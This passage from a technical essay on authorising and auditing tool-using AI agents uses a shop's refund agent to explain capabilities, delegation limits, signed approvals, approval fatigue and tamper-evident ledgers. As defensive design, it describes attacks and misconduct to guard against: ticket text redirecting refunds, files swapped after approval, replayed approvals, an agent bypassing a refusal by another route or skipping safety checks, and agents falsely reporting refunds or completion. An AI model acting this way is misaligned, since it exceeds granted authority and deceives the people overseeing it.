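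Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the attacker's account was not on the operator's list. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, though these tests had first exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which refused amounts above a limit but accepted the special value "not a number" because a computer does not count it as greater than anything. In another test, a model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, but none of its 29 unauthorised attempts succeeded. The same person designed the gate and the tests, and a longer attack might find more mistakes.

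The list of permitted values must come from outside the model. If the model reads the order number from the ticket and writes it into the policy, a false sentence in the ticket corrupts both the request and the check. The shop's ticket system should instead look up the order in the customer's account before the model reads her message.

### Capabilities

Tymshare's compiler had ambient authority, meaning that it only had to name a file and the operating system would check whether the compiler was generally allowed to write there. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are references that a program cannot forge and that both identify an object and permit certain acts on it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

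The two approaches look like this for the refund:

```
Ambient:     refund(order = 6120, amount = 120)
             The proxy adds a credential for all orders.

Capability:  c.refund(amount = 120)
             c permits one refund on order 5083, up to 120 euros.
```

The model can write "6120" anywhere, but c will still refer to the same order. Microsoft's handles resemble capabilities because they fix the destination and the operation. They prevent confusion only if something other than the agent's request determines which handles the agent gets. A proxy that issues a handle for any order the agent names is still a confused deputy.

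An agent can also misuse a capability it legitimately holds. If it handles 20 tickets in one session and has a capability for each, text in one ticket might lead it to issue a refund on another. The shop can prevent this by giving each ticket its own session. An operating system's kernel can stop programs from forging capabilities, but between networked services a capability is often just a string that anyone can copy, so it should stay in the proxy or work only for one session.

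Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, and that they performed well. He gives no measurements, and his company sold a capability-based system.

### Delegation from user to agent to sub-agent

An employee who starts an agent lends it some authority, and the agent may pass part of this on to a sub-agent that does some of the work. At each step, permissions should stay the same or shrink:

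P(employee) ⊇ P(agent) ⊇ P(sub-agent)

An employee who can refund any order up to 500 euros might let the agent edit the billing code and refund order 5083 up to 120 euros. A sub-agent that only runs tests would then get access to the code but no permission to make refunds.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The payment goes through because the credential is valid and the service cannot detect that the user never authorised a payment. If the sub-agent could use only those of its permissions that the user's task also included, it could not have paid.

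The agent also has to divide its spending limit among its sub-agents, unless a shared counter covers them all. Without either safeguard, two sub-agents that each receive the agent's full 120-euro limit could together spend 240 euros.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also requires cryptographic proof that the authority at every step traces back to a grant from a human. For example, each party can sign a grant that names the recipient, the permissions, the expiry time and the earlier grant it derives from. The payments service can then follow the grants back to the employee and check that none exceeds the one before it. A complete chain shows whose authority the sub-agent used, but not whether the employee wanted that refund.

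Withdrawing authority halfway through a task is harder than refusing it at the start. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", sub-agents that keep running after someone has shut down their supervising agent. OpenAI treats stopping work and revoking authority as separate operations. The shop needs to be able to do both, because a token may remain valid at another service after its task has ended, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

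When several people share one agent, a user with few permissions may be able to use the agent's broader ones. They could also give it an instruction that it stores in memory and later follows in an administrator's session. Before the model starts work, Azure SRE Agent therefore uses the caller's role to decide which tools, memory and credentials are available. Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it.

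According to the product documentation, when the agent's own identity lacks permission, the system asks the user to approve the action, then carries it out with the user's credentials. The action stays within the user's authority but exceeds the permissions the company gave the agent, so the protection then depends on the user's judgement.

Delegation can also undermine separation of duties. Jing quotes an analysis by the company Kovrr, which points out that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by going through one another. If a billing agent needs a second agent's approval for large refunds but can start that agent and write its instructions, the approval adds nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that models generally aren't trained to question the authority of whoever instructs them, so the second agent may well accept the request as legitimate.

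A chain of grants lets the payments service trace both the request and the approval back to people. If both lead to the same employee, that employee has in effect approved their own request, however many agents were involved. The service should then require approval from someone else.

### Tying an approval to what runs

An approval stored as a simple "yes" can be as dangerous as a reusable token. An agent might get approval for one file and run another, or use the approval twice. The gate can prevent this by issuing an approval code for each action it allows:

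a = MAC_K(H(bytes), operation, target, expiry, nonce)

H is a hash function, which turns the exact bytes of a request or program into a short digest. In practice, nobody can find different bytes with the same digest. A MAC (message authentication code) is a code that only someone with the secret key K can compute. A nonce is a value used only once. The gate and the executor have K, but the agent does not.

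For the refund, the gate might approve the following at 14:05:

```
bytes:      {"order": 5083, "amount": "120.00", "currency": "EUR"}
operation:  refund
target:     payments service, shop's main account
expiry:     14:10 today
nonce:      9c41e7
```

The executor makes its own copy of the bytes, computes their digest and uses K to recompute the code. It continues only if the recomputed code matches a, the approval has not expired, and the nonce is not on its list of used values. It adds the nonce to that list and then sends the copied request.

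| Attempt | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The agent changes 120.00 to 1200.00 | The digest H(bytes) |
| Misuse for another act | The agent uses the same bytes to charge the customer 120 euros | The operation |
| Redirection | The agent sends the refund through another of the shop's accounts | The target |
| Delay | The agent keeps the approval until next week, when an employee may already have paid | The expiry time |
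| Replay | The agent submits the approved refund twice | The nonce |

The agent can safely carry such an approval, since it permits only the action that the gate has already allowed.

The executor must run the same copy that it checked. If it checks a file and then opens it again, an attacker can replace the file in between. The executor also has to keep each nonce at least until the approval expires. For a script, the digest covers the script's own bytes but not other files that it loads, so the gate has to pin those as well. Because the executor has K, it could forge approvals. A digital signature avoids this, since only the gate has the signing key and the executor can only verify signatures.

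Jing found that his gate needed both the byte check and the single-use rule. His first version checked only the digest of the stated intention, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run the new one. In tests that executed the files, two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file. After he fixed this, none of the seven ran.

His benchmark has 31 cases in which an agent alters something after approval or misuses an approval. Having the executor recheck the file's bytes raised the number of cases blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%). Nothing else differed between the two versions, so the improvement is due to the recheck. With only 31 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 90.3% figure is about 75% to 97%.

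An earlier version also accepted some approvals that an agent had already used, blocking 77.8% of replay attempts. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. The executor now records each use itself, so a used approval stays invalid even if a later clean-up step fails. The replay flaw had looked like an ordinary pass in the summary results, and Jing found it only by reusing an approval. He wrote and ran all these tests himself on one machine, so they are better evidence that the flaws are easy to miss than of how often real attacks would succeed.

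### Approval fatigue

The code guarantees that the executor runs what someone approved, but not that the person read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. A more informative test used dangerous commands. According to the website Hyrax, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, but not the low rate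 at the start. The test also supports a feature that Anthropic was promoting.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Those who had to approve or reject each action allowed 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%). They allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, so they were not simply agreeing to everything.

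Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 66.8%. They received fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action (10.9 on average, against 18), yet blocked less overreach. Perhaps setting the rules made them more trusting, though Yan did not establish the cause. The groups' approval rates are not strictly comparable, because "never" rules blocked some actions without people having to decide on them. Nobody risked real money or data, and the sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue over a working week.

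Prompts may also fail to tell people what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed the command that starts a script but not what the script would do to the user's files. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination.

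Refusing an agent's request may not stop the agent either. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee could no longer tell whether the agent respected the intended limit. A gate should therefore block the effect the person refused, not just one command that would cause it.

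Asking for approval less often requires a way to decide which actions can proceed without it. Microsoft currently lets Azure SRE Agent read without approval, requires approval for changes and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard that will evaluate each operation together with its target and the evidence for it. In an earlier failure, the agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, but the logging service failed after the third. The agent recalled a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. Its permissions allowed the shutdown even though it lacked the required evidence that this was safe.

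The shop can keep the number of approval requests low by requiring approval only for refunds above its limit of 120 euros. If it makes 50,000 refunds a year and 2% exceed the limit, its employees review about four refunds each working day instead of all 200 or so. Each request should show the order, what the customer paid and owed, and any earlier refunds. These facts should come from the shop's own records, because the agent's explanation may repeat a false claim from the ticket.

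## What makes a ledger hard to alter unnoticed?

An approval code convinces the executor at 14:05. Months later, the customer, her bank or an auditor may want to know who allowed the refund, and they may have only the ledger to go by. They also have reason to doubt it, because the shop keeps it. A ledger can mislead them in five ways:

1. Someone changes an entry. The gate allowed the refund by rule, but the entry now names a manager who approved it.
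2. Someone deletes an entry from the middle, such as a refusal that came before the permission.
3. Someone cuts off the end, so that the ledger stops just before the payment.
4. The shop shows different histories to different readers. The bank gets a ledger with the refund, and the tax office gets one without it.
5. The writer records a falsehood in the first place, or leaves out something that happened.

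With some help from outside parties, cryptography can expose altered or deleted entries, truncation and conflicting histories in a ledger, but not entries that were false when recorded.

Many systems, including Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol, sign each entry. A signature shows whose key signed the entry, and it stops matching if anyone without that key changes the text. But if someone removes an entry, the remaining signatures are still valid. Mih (2026) points out in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* that a reader of individually signed entries can't tell an honest archive from a curated one. The entries therefore have to be linked to one another.

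### Hash chains

The simplest link is a hash chain. It uses a hash function H, like the one in the approval code, to compute a digest for each entry from the entry's text and the digest before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Four entries from the refund might look like this:

```
e1  14:05:01  model proposes refund, order 5083, 120.00 EUR   h1 = H(h0, e1)
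e2  14:05:02  gate allows it by rule, no human asked          h2 = H(h1, e2)
e3  14:05:03  executor sends it to the payments service       h3 = H(h2, e3)
e4  14:05:05  payments service confirms 120.00 EUR            h4 = H(h3, e4)
```

Suppose the refund turns out to be a mistake, and an employee changes e2 to "approved by a manager". Anyone who recomputes the digest of that entry gets a value other than h2. If the employee replaces h2 with the new value, h3 no longer matches, because h2 was part of its input, and if the employee then replaces h3, h4 no longer matches. Deleting e2 also breaks the chain, since e3 then follows h1 instead of h2.

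But the employee can recompute h4 too. Nothing in the formula is secret, so someone who controls the whole file needs only three hash computations to produce a chain that passes every check. Recomputing even a million entries would take an ordinary computer a few seconds at most.

The chain becomes useful when somebody else holds a recent digest. Suppose the shop sends h4 to its payments provider at 14:06. The employee's new chain ends in a different value, and nobody knows how to find altered entries that would end in h4. The provider needs only the digest, typically 32 bytes, and doesn't have to read the shop's records. Its copy can reveal changes only to entries up to e4. If it held only h1, the change to e2 would go unnoticed.

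Removing entries from the end is even easier than changing one. If the employee removes e4, the other three entries still form a valid chain, and there is nothing to repair. Only someone who has h4 or knows there were four entries can detect the removal.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) suggests that machines exchange digests as they deal with one another. With each refund, the shop would send its latest digest to the payments provider, which would record it in its ledger and reply with its own latest digest for the shop to record. Neither could then rewrite its history without contradicting the other's ledger.

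### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey were mainly concerned with machines that have no permanent connection to anyone trustworthy, such as an electronic wallet. The machine has to protect its old entries even after an attacker takes it over. Their solution adds a message authentication code to each entry and changes the key every time:

m_i = MAC(k_i, h_i), and then k_(i+1) = H(k_i)

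The machine erases each key k_i as soon as it has computed the next key, k_(i+1). A trusted machine elsewhere has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every code.

Suppose an attacker takes over the shop's server after the fourth entry and finds k_5 in its memory. To change e2 without detection, he would have to recover k_2 by running the hash function backwards, and nobody knows how to do that. He can delete old entries but can't write valid replacements, so if he continues the log, the gap will be visible. He can also cut off the end and write nothing more. In this scheme, a properly finished log has a closing entry, and the attacker can't create one at an earlier position. The trusted machine will notice that the closing entry is missing, though a crash could also explain that.

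Entries written after the break-in are not protected, because the attacker can derive every later key from k_5 and record whatever he likes with valid codes. Schneier and Kelsey warn that he could record a phony attack hours after the real one, which would mislead investigators about which entries to believe. If he breaks in before the machine has replaced its current key, the latest entry is unprotected too. The machine also has to erase old keys completely. A platform that saves snapshots of a machine's memory, as some sandbox platforms do, may preserve them by accident.

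Erasing keys does not stop a dishonest owner from copying the first key at the start and later rewriting everything. The trusted machine could also forge entries, but replacing the codes with digital signatures would prevent that, as signatures do for approvals. Kelsey, quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), credits Jason Holt with that extension.

Schneier and Kelsey themselves say that a machine with a constant, reliable connection should send each new entry to the trusted machine immediately. A shop's server is normally online, so this is the better choice there. Evolving keys are more useful for an agent on a laptop that may work offline for hours.

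### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. To prove that an old entry belongs to the chain that ends in a given digest, the ledger's operator has to supply data for every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that this could take 800 megabytes for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their own design needed about 3 kilobytes.

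They used a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until a single one, the root, remains. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses nearly the same tree. For four entries, it looks like this:

```
             R4
           /    \
          p      q
         / \    / \
        a   b  c   d
        |   |  |   |
        e1  e2 e3  e4

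a = H(0, e1)      p = H(1, a, b)
b = H(0, e2)      q = H(1, c, d)
c = H(0, e3)
d = H(0, e4)      R4 = H(1, p, q)
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies a 0 prefix for hashing an entry and a 1 prefix for hashing a pair of digests, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry. The root depends on every entry, so changing entry e2 changes its digest b, the parent digest p and the root R4.

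An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. An auditor who already has R4 and wants to check e2 receives e2, a and q. She computes b from e2, then p from a and b, then the root from p and q. If the root equals R4, e2 is in the tree, and she has confirmed this without reading the other three entries.

The proof contains one digest for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A million entries need 20 levels, because 2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The proof therefore has at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a hash chain of a million entries, a proof would need half a million digests on average, or about 16 megabytes.

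A consistency proof shows that a newer ledger still contains an older one unchanged. Suppose the shop adds three more entries, and s is the combined digest of those three. The new root is

R7 = H(1, R4, s)

An auditor who has kept R4 receives s and R7, recomputes the formula and compares the result with R7. If the shop had changed or deleted one of the first four entries, the formula would need a different value in place of R4, so the auditor's result would not match. A shop that removes entries from the end can't produce a proof either, because a shorter ledger doesn't extend a longer one. This example needs only one digest because the new tree contains the whole old tree intact. Growth from three entries to seven takes four digests, and a ledger of a million entries takes at most 21.

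These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log operator who knows nobody will check a given root can freely tamper with the entries behind it. Checking a random sample of roots can be enough to catch repeated tampering. If an auditor checks 5% of roots, one false root will probably escape, but the chance of missing all of 100 false roots is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%.

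An auditor may also want to know that a list, such as all refunds above 120 euros, is complete. Crosby and Wallach extend the tree so that each digest also covers the largest amount beneath it. The shop can then skip a branch whose largest refund is 90 euros by supplying that branch's digest and maximum, but it can't hide a branch that contains a refund of 1,200 euros. The guarantee depends on the amounts recorded in the entries, so if the runtime recorded the 1,200 as 12, the list would omit that refund and still pass.

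### Checkpoints and witnesses

A shop that wants to deceive its readers can keep two trees, one with the refund and one without. Each reader gets valid proofs from one tree and never learns about the other. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log could do this, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party. To avoid having to trust the log, readers have to compare roots with one another or have someone do it for them.

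Mih's draft, a proposal to the body that sets internet standards, gives this job to witnesses. The shop keeps its ledger to itself and regularly signs a checkpoint, a short statement with the number of entries, a commitment to all of them (comparable to a root), the same two values from the previous checkpoint, and the time. The witness then takes these steps:

1. It compares the "previous" values with the last checkpoint it accepted from this ledger.
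2. It verifies a consistency proof between the old and new states.
3. If both checks succeed, it confirms the checkpoint with its own signature and keeps a copy.
4. If either fails, it refuses, and treats the failure as evidence of tampering and not as an error to retry.

An honest witness will therefore never sign for both of the shop's trees. The shop could still show one tree to witness A and the other to witness B, then send the bank to A and the tax office to B. Readers can prevent this by requiring signatures from overlapping groups. If every reader requires signatures from q of the n witnesses, any two groups of q share at least 2q − n members. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the two groups share at least three witnesses, who would all have to be dishonest for the shop to succeed. If each reader requires only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough.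 However, when four are required, the failure of any two witnesses would prevent new checkpoints.

The shop also declares the longest interval it will allow between checkpoints, so a missing checkpoint is a warning. The interval limits backdating too. With a checkpoint every ten minutes and a witness that replies in five seconds, the shop has about ten minutes to invent an entry and pass it off as older. New entries are no better protected than those in an ordinary private ledger until a witness has signed a checkpoint that covers them.

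A timestamping service, which signs a digest together with the current time, shows only that the digest existed at that time, not that the ledger behind it continues the earlier one. A witness that the shop runs itself adds no protection against the shop. Even an honest witness can't rule out an undeclared second ledger under another name. Mih's draft is a specification without test results, so it gives no evidence of how reliably witnesses would respond.

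Witnesses never receive the entries, which matters when tickets contain customers' personal data. In Mih's design, the ledger holds only digests of records that the shop stores elsewhere. The shop can erase a record without changing the ledger, though it can then no longer prove what the record contained. The shop can also encrypt each entry with a separate key and give an auditor only the keys to the entries they need to read. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) use this method in *Agent Flight Recorder*, but warn that someone who obtains the key for a whole batch can derive the key of every entry in it.

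### Write-once stores, witnessed logs and blockchains

Witnesses, write-once stores and public blockchains can each put a ledger's history beyond its owner's control. A write-once store accepts new data but does not allow existing data to be changed or deleted. A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend by agreed rules, so no single party can rewrite it. A company can publish a root there, which is called anchoring.

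| | Write-once store | Witnessed log | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What readers must trust | The store and whoever runs it | That enough witnesses are honest and independent of the shop | That the chain remains available and permanent, and that they have the shop's correct identity on it |
| Delay before an entry is protected | The time to write it | The checkpoint interval and the witnesses' replies | The anchoring interval and the chain's confirmation time |
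| Cost | Storage for every entry | Small proofs and signatures, and someone to run the witnesses | A fee for each anchor |
| Different histories | Possible if readers use different stores | Exposed if readers' witnesses overlap sufficiently | Exposed if they appear under one identity |

Of these, only a write-once store prevents entries from being altered. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting a file, and mention write-once discs and paper printouts as alternatives. The astronomer Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Crosby and Wallach caution that commercial write-only appliances are secure only if they operate correctly. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log within the operator's own trust domain can make tampering evident, but readers still have to trust the operator.

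Several projects apply these methods to agents. *Right to History* (2026) applies Certificate Transparency's Merkle logs to agent actions at the operating-system level. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) seals the record of each agent run with a signature, an outside timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. In his tests, verification rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain. Their recorder links events in a hash chain, gathers them into batches and computes a Merkle root M_t for each batch t. It then links the batches:

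R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1))

For each batch, the system publishes only a value, R_t, and a reference to the previous value, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. Its recorder added about 48 microseconds to a typical event and detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork in the tests. Perfect detection is expected here because altering an entry changes its digest. The results show that the software works as designed, but they provide little evidence about attackers who feed it false data.

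Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost 2.30 dollars on a low-cost network built on top of a blockchain, based on fees measured on a test network. If the shop makes 50,000 refunds a year with four entries each, it would pay about 4.60 dollars a year. But at 200 refunds a day it would fill only eight batches daily, so an attacker might have an hour or more to rewrite recent entries. Anchoring every ten minutes around the clock would shorten that window and cost about 120 dollars a year at the same price per anchor. Fees on public blockchains vary, so these figures are rough estimates.

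The recorder avoids a long delay because the agent doesn't wait for the anchor. Waiting adds more delay. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) describes a system that checks anchored grants of authority while a request is pending. These checks added about 24.5 milliseconds on average, or 45.9%. The increase was about 12.5% for a single delegation and over 60% for a chain of three.

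Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets strangers verify a record without agreeing in advance on whom to trust. That is true of where the digest is stored, but under their design readers must still learn from the shop which blockchain identity is its own, and a dishonest shop could use a second one that it never mentions. Someone also has to keep the entries, because the blockchain holds only 32-byte roots. If the shop loses or withholds the entries, the anchor proves that some record existed but not what it contained.

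They recommend a hash chain with write-once storage for internal audits, and say that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when the parties already agree on an auditor. The shop, its bank and its payments provider have standing contracts and can name witnesses in them, so a blockchain would add little. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies' agents deal with each other and neither company accepts the other's choice of witness.

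### A false first entry

Suppose the runtime sends 120 euros to order 6120 but records the payment as going to order 5083. The false entry gets a correct digest and a valid code, the tree includes it, and the witnesses sign the checkpoint. Every later check correctly confirms that nobody has changed the entry since then.

Leaving an action out of the ledger works equally well. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof, which we can apply to the shop. In one case, the agent makes a single refund and records it. In the other, it also makes a second, forbidden refund that it doesn't record. The entries, signatures and checkpoints are identical in both cases, so no test of them can distinguish the two. The absence of entries showing a violation therefore can't prove that the agent kept the rules, although one authenticated entry can prove that it broke a rule if the auditor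 also has a complete list of what it was allowed to do.

The same paper cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in agents' records. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Because of how a hash chain works, it would miss such cases no matter how many were tested. The outside log's result depends on it observing events independently of the harness.

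Stronger seals don't prevent false entries either. Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record of a run, and that no later check will detect it. Omega, the system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), uses special hardware to protect its log from the cloud operator, but its entries can still be no more accurate than the information that reaches the logger.

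A sealed ledger stops a writer from changing an entry later unnoticed. If the payments service's list shows that the money went to order 6120, the shop can't quietly correct its ledger entry to match, because the witnesses have already signed the original. But someone has to compare the two records, and whoever falsified the ledger entry must not control the payments service's list.

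## Which component should write the record, and when?

A ledger entry is evidence of an event only if its writer could observe the event and the agent could not influence what the writer observed. Hash chains and witnesses preserve what the writer recorded, but they can't add to it.

Suppose the gate copies the model's reason for the refund, "overcharged on order 5083", into the ledger. The gate observed that text, but the model wrote it, so the entry proves only that the model gave this reason. If the gate also looks up the order in a database that the agent can't change, it can record that the customer paid 120 euros too much. That entry is evidence of what the database contained when the gate made its decision.

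### Four events and six possible writers

A refund involves four events. In the request, the model proposes to refund 120 euros on order 5083. In the decision, the gate allows or refuses it. Execution is the executor's call to the payments service, and the effect is the refund itself. A log might record all four as one line, "refund 120.00 OK", but that line would look the same if the executor had called the service twice or not at all.

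| Writer | What it can record first-hand | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its request and the reason it gives | Whether any tool ran |
| Runtime | The request, and the reply that came back | What a script did, or anything at all once hostile code controls the runtime |
| Gate | The request it received, its decision and the rule it applied | Whether the executor acted on the decision |
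| Executor | The exact request it sent, and the service's reply | The outcome if no reply came, and refunds by another route |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | The order and amount in an encrypted request |
| Payments service | The request it received and the refund it made | The ticket, the approval, and requests that the gate refused |

No single component can record all four events. The executor and the payments service have no record of refused requests, so an auditor needs the gate's entries to find out whether the agent first tried five other orders. Only the operating system can record each file that the clean-up script deletes. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a harness's log covers what happened in the session but not yet the session's outcome. The payments service can record only that it issued the refund, while the customer's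 bank can record whether the money arrived.

### Reporting a refund that never happened

A model may tell a customer "I have refunded 120 euros" without calling the refund tool. A ledger built from the model's reports would then contain a refund that never happened.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) has the runtime write a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, digests of the input and output, the number of results and an authentication code whose key the model doesn't have. A checker compares the model's answer with the receipts. If the answer mentions a refund but there is no receipt for one, the refund call never took place.

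Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed answers, 1,200 of which contained a falsehood he had inserted. The checker detected 94.2% of references to calls that never ran, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Looking up a receipt is exact, but the checker relies partly on the model to label its own claims, and models did not always do so. Falsehoods that models produce on their own may also be harder to detect than inserted ones.

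The receipts protect against a mistaken model, but whoever controls the runtime has the key and can write a valid receipt for a refund that never happened.

### A receipt from the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, therefore gives the job to the service that receives the call. His protocol, Sello, is meant for an agent that runs on someone else's computers, so that its owner can check its actions without trusting the host. The shop's refund would go as follows:

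1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains the shop's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The payments service makes the refund and writes a receipt with digests of the request and reply, the result and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the shop can read it, then signs it with the service's own key.
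4. It publishes the receipt in a public log with witnesses, where the shop can find it by a digest of the token.

Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time on a laptop, and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the delay of sending it to a public log.

The host can't forge these receipts, but the shop may still get an incomplete set. An agent that acts without calling a participating service produces no receipt. A service can collude with the host. The log's operator can also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten will pass every check. The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

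A shop can get much of the benefit without the protocol, because its payments provider already keeps a list of refunds that the agent can't edit. That list is enough for the shop's own checks. A signed receipt would help more in a dispute with a bank or auditor, who might suspect the shop of editing its copy.

### Actions that avoid the gate

Most of the entries so far come from the gate and the executor, which record only what passes through them. If hostile test code obtains the payments token and calls the service directly to issue a refund, it bypasses both the limit and the ledger. More detail in the gate's entries wouldn't reveal that refund, because it never passed through the gate. A complete record therefore depends on complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that the system check every access.

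The payments service's list can reveal such a refund because the money has to pass through the service. The shop should give the executor its own token. If employees use the same token for manual refunds, the list will regularly contain refunds missing from the agent's ledger, and people will stop investigating them. With a separate token, every unmatched refund means an entry went missing or someone else has the token.

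Nothing outside the execution environment records actions that happen entirely inside it. If a script reads another customer's file and sends nothing out, only the operating system could have recorded the read, and code that takes over the kernel can suppress that record.

### Before execution, after it, or both

If the executor records a refund only after issuing it, a crash in between leaves a refund with no entry. If it writes the entry only beforehand, the ledger contains the refund whether or not it happened. The executor should therefore record the intended refund, make sure the entry has reached the disk, send the request, and then record the result.

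```
14:05:02  ledger    intent, refund on order 5083, 120.00 EUR
14:05:03  executor  sends the request
14:05:03  service   makes the refund
          the executor crashes
          ledger    no result
```

If the ledger has an intention without a result, whoever restarts the executor can see that this refund needs investigating. They have to check with the payments service to find out whether the money went out, because the ledger would look the same if the crash had come one second earlier.

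*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* measured how much each of these steps contributes. Its runtime recorded the intended action, marked it as under way, sent it and recorded the result. After a crash, the runtime queried the target to check whether the action had taken effect. The study replayed model outputs from 24 constructed cases while injecting faults, with 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems.

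In one comparison, the runtime recovered correctly in all 300 trials with everything switched on, but in only 200 without the ledger entries. In a related comparison, also without those entries, all 170 actions that had taken effect were left without a final entry. When the ledger stayed on but the runtime could no longer query the target, it never repeated an action. However, it couldn't determine what had happened in any of the 100 crashes that came after an effect.

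The target was a small database on the same machine, and the experimenter controlled both. A real payments service may respond late or may not offer a way to query it. The perfect scores were also measured on a limited set of faults, so the differences between configurations are more informative than the rates themselves.

### A shared operation identifier

To look up a particular refund, the executor needs an identifier that it shares with the payments service. It can create a random one before it records its intention, and send it with the request. The gate, executor and payments service then all store the same identifier. The time of the refund isn't a reliable identifier, because clocks differ and two customers may each get 120 euros in the same minute.

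Many services use such an identifier as an idempotency key, which means they carry out a request with a given key only once and return the original result for any repeat. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking before a retry is no substitute. Suppose the executor requests a refund without a key, has no reply by 14:05, finds no refund in the service's list and sends the request again. If the first request was only delayed and arrives at 14:07, both refunds go through and the customer gets 240 euros. Until then, the executor can't distinguish a delayed request from a lost one. Checking works only if no request can take longer than a known time Δ and refunds appear in the list within a known time λ. The executor can then wait Δ + λ before it checks, but few services publish such limits.

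Li tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes with injected faults. The strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of episodes when an immediate check could reveal what had happened, but in 56% when the first request was still on its way. Offering a key on every action lowered the overall duplication rate from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had omitted the key on its first attempt or changed it for the retry, which is a good reason to have the executor attach the key. In 90% of episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report would rarely have revealed the problem.

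Shared identifiers also let the shop compare its ledger with the service's list. One evening the two might look like this:

| Identifier | Gate | Executor | Payments service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7f3a | Allowed 120 euros, order 5083 | Sent, no result | Refunded 120 euros, order 5083 |
| 81c0 | Allowed 45 euros, order 5090 | Sent, confirmed | Refunded 45 euros, order 5090 |
| None | No entry | No entry | Refunded 120 euros, order 6120 |

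The gate allowed 165 euros and the service paid 285. The first row comes from the crash described above. The shop can check the service's list to find out what happened, then add a new entry with the result, leaving the old one unchanged.

The last row accounts for the missing 120 euros. An employee may have made this refund by hand, the ledger may have lost its entries, or someone may have used the token outside the executor. The shop first checks which token the payments service accepted. If it was an employee's, the ledger is not at fault. If it was the executor's, the shop checks the network exit's log for a connection to the service at that time. A connection from the executor's machine suggests that the ledger lost entries or the executor was compromised. If there is no connection, the token has probably leaked, and the shop should revoke it before investigating further.

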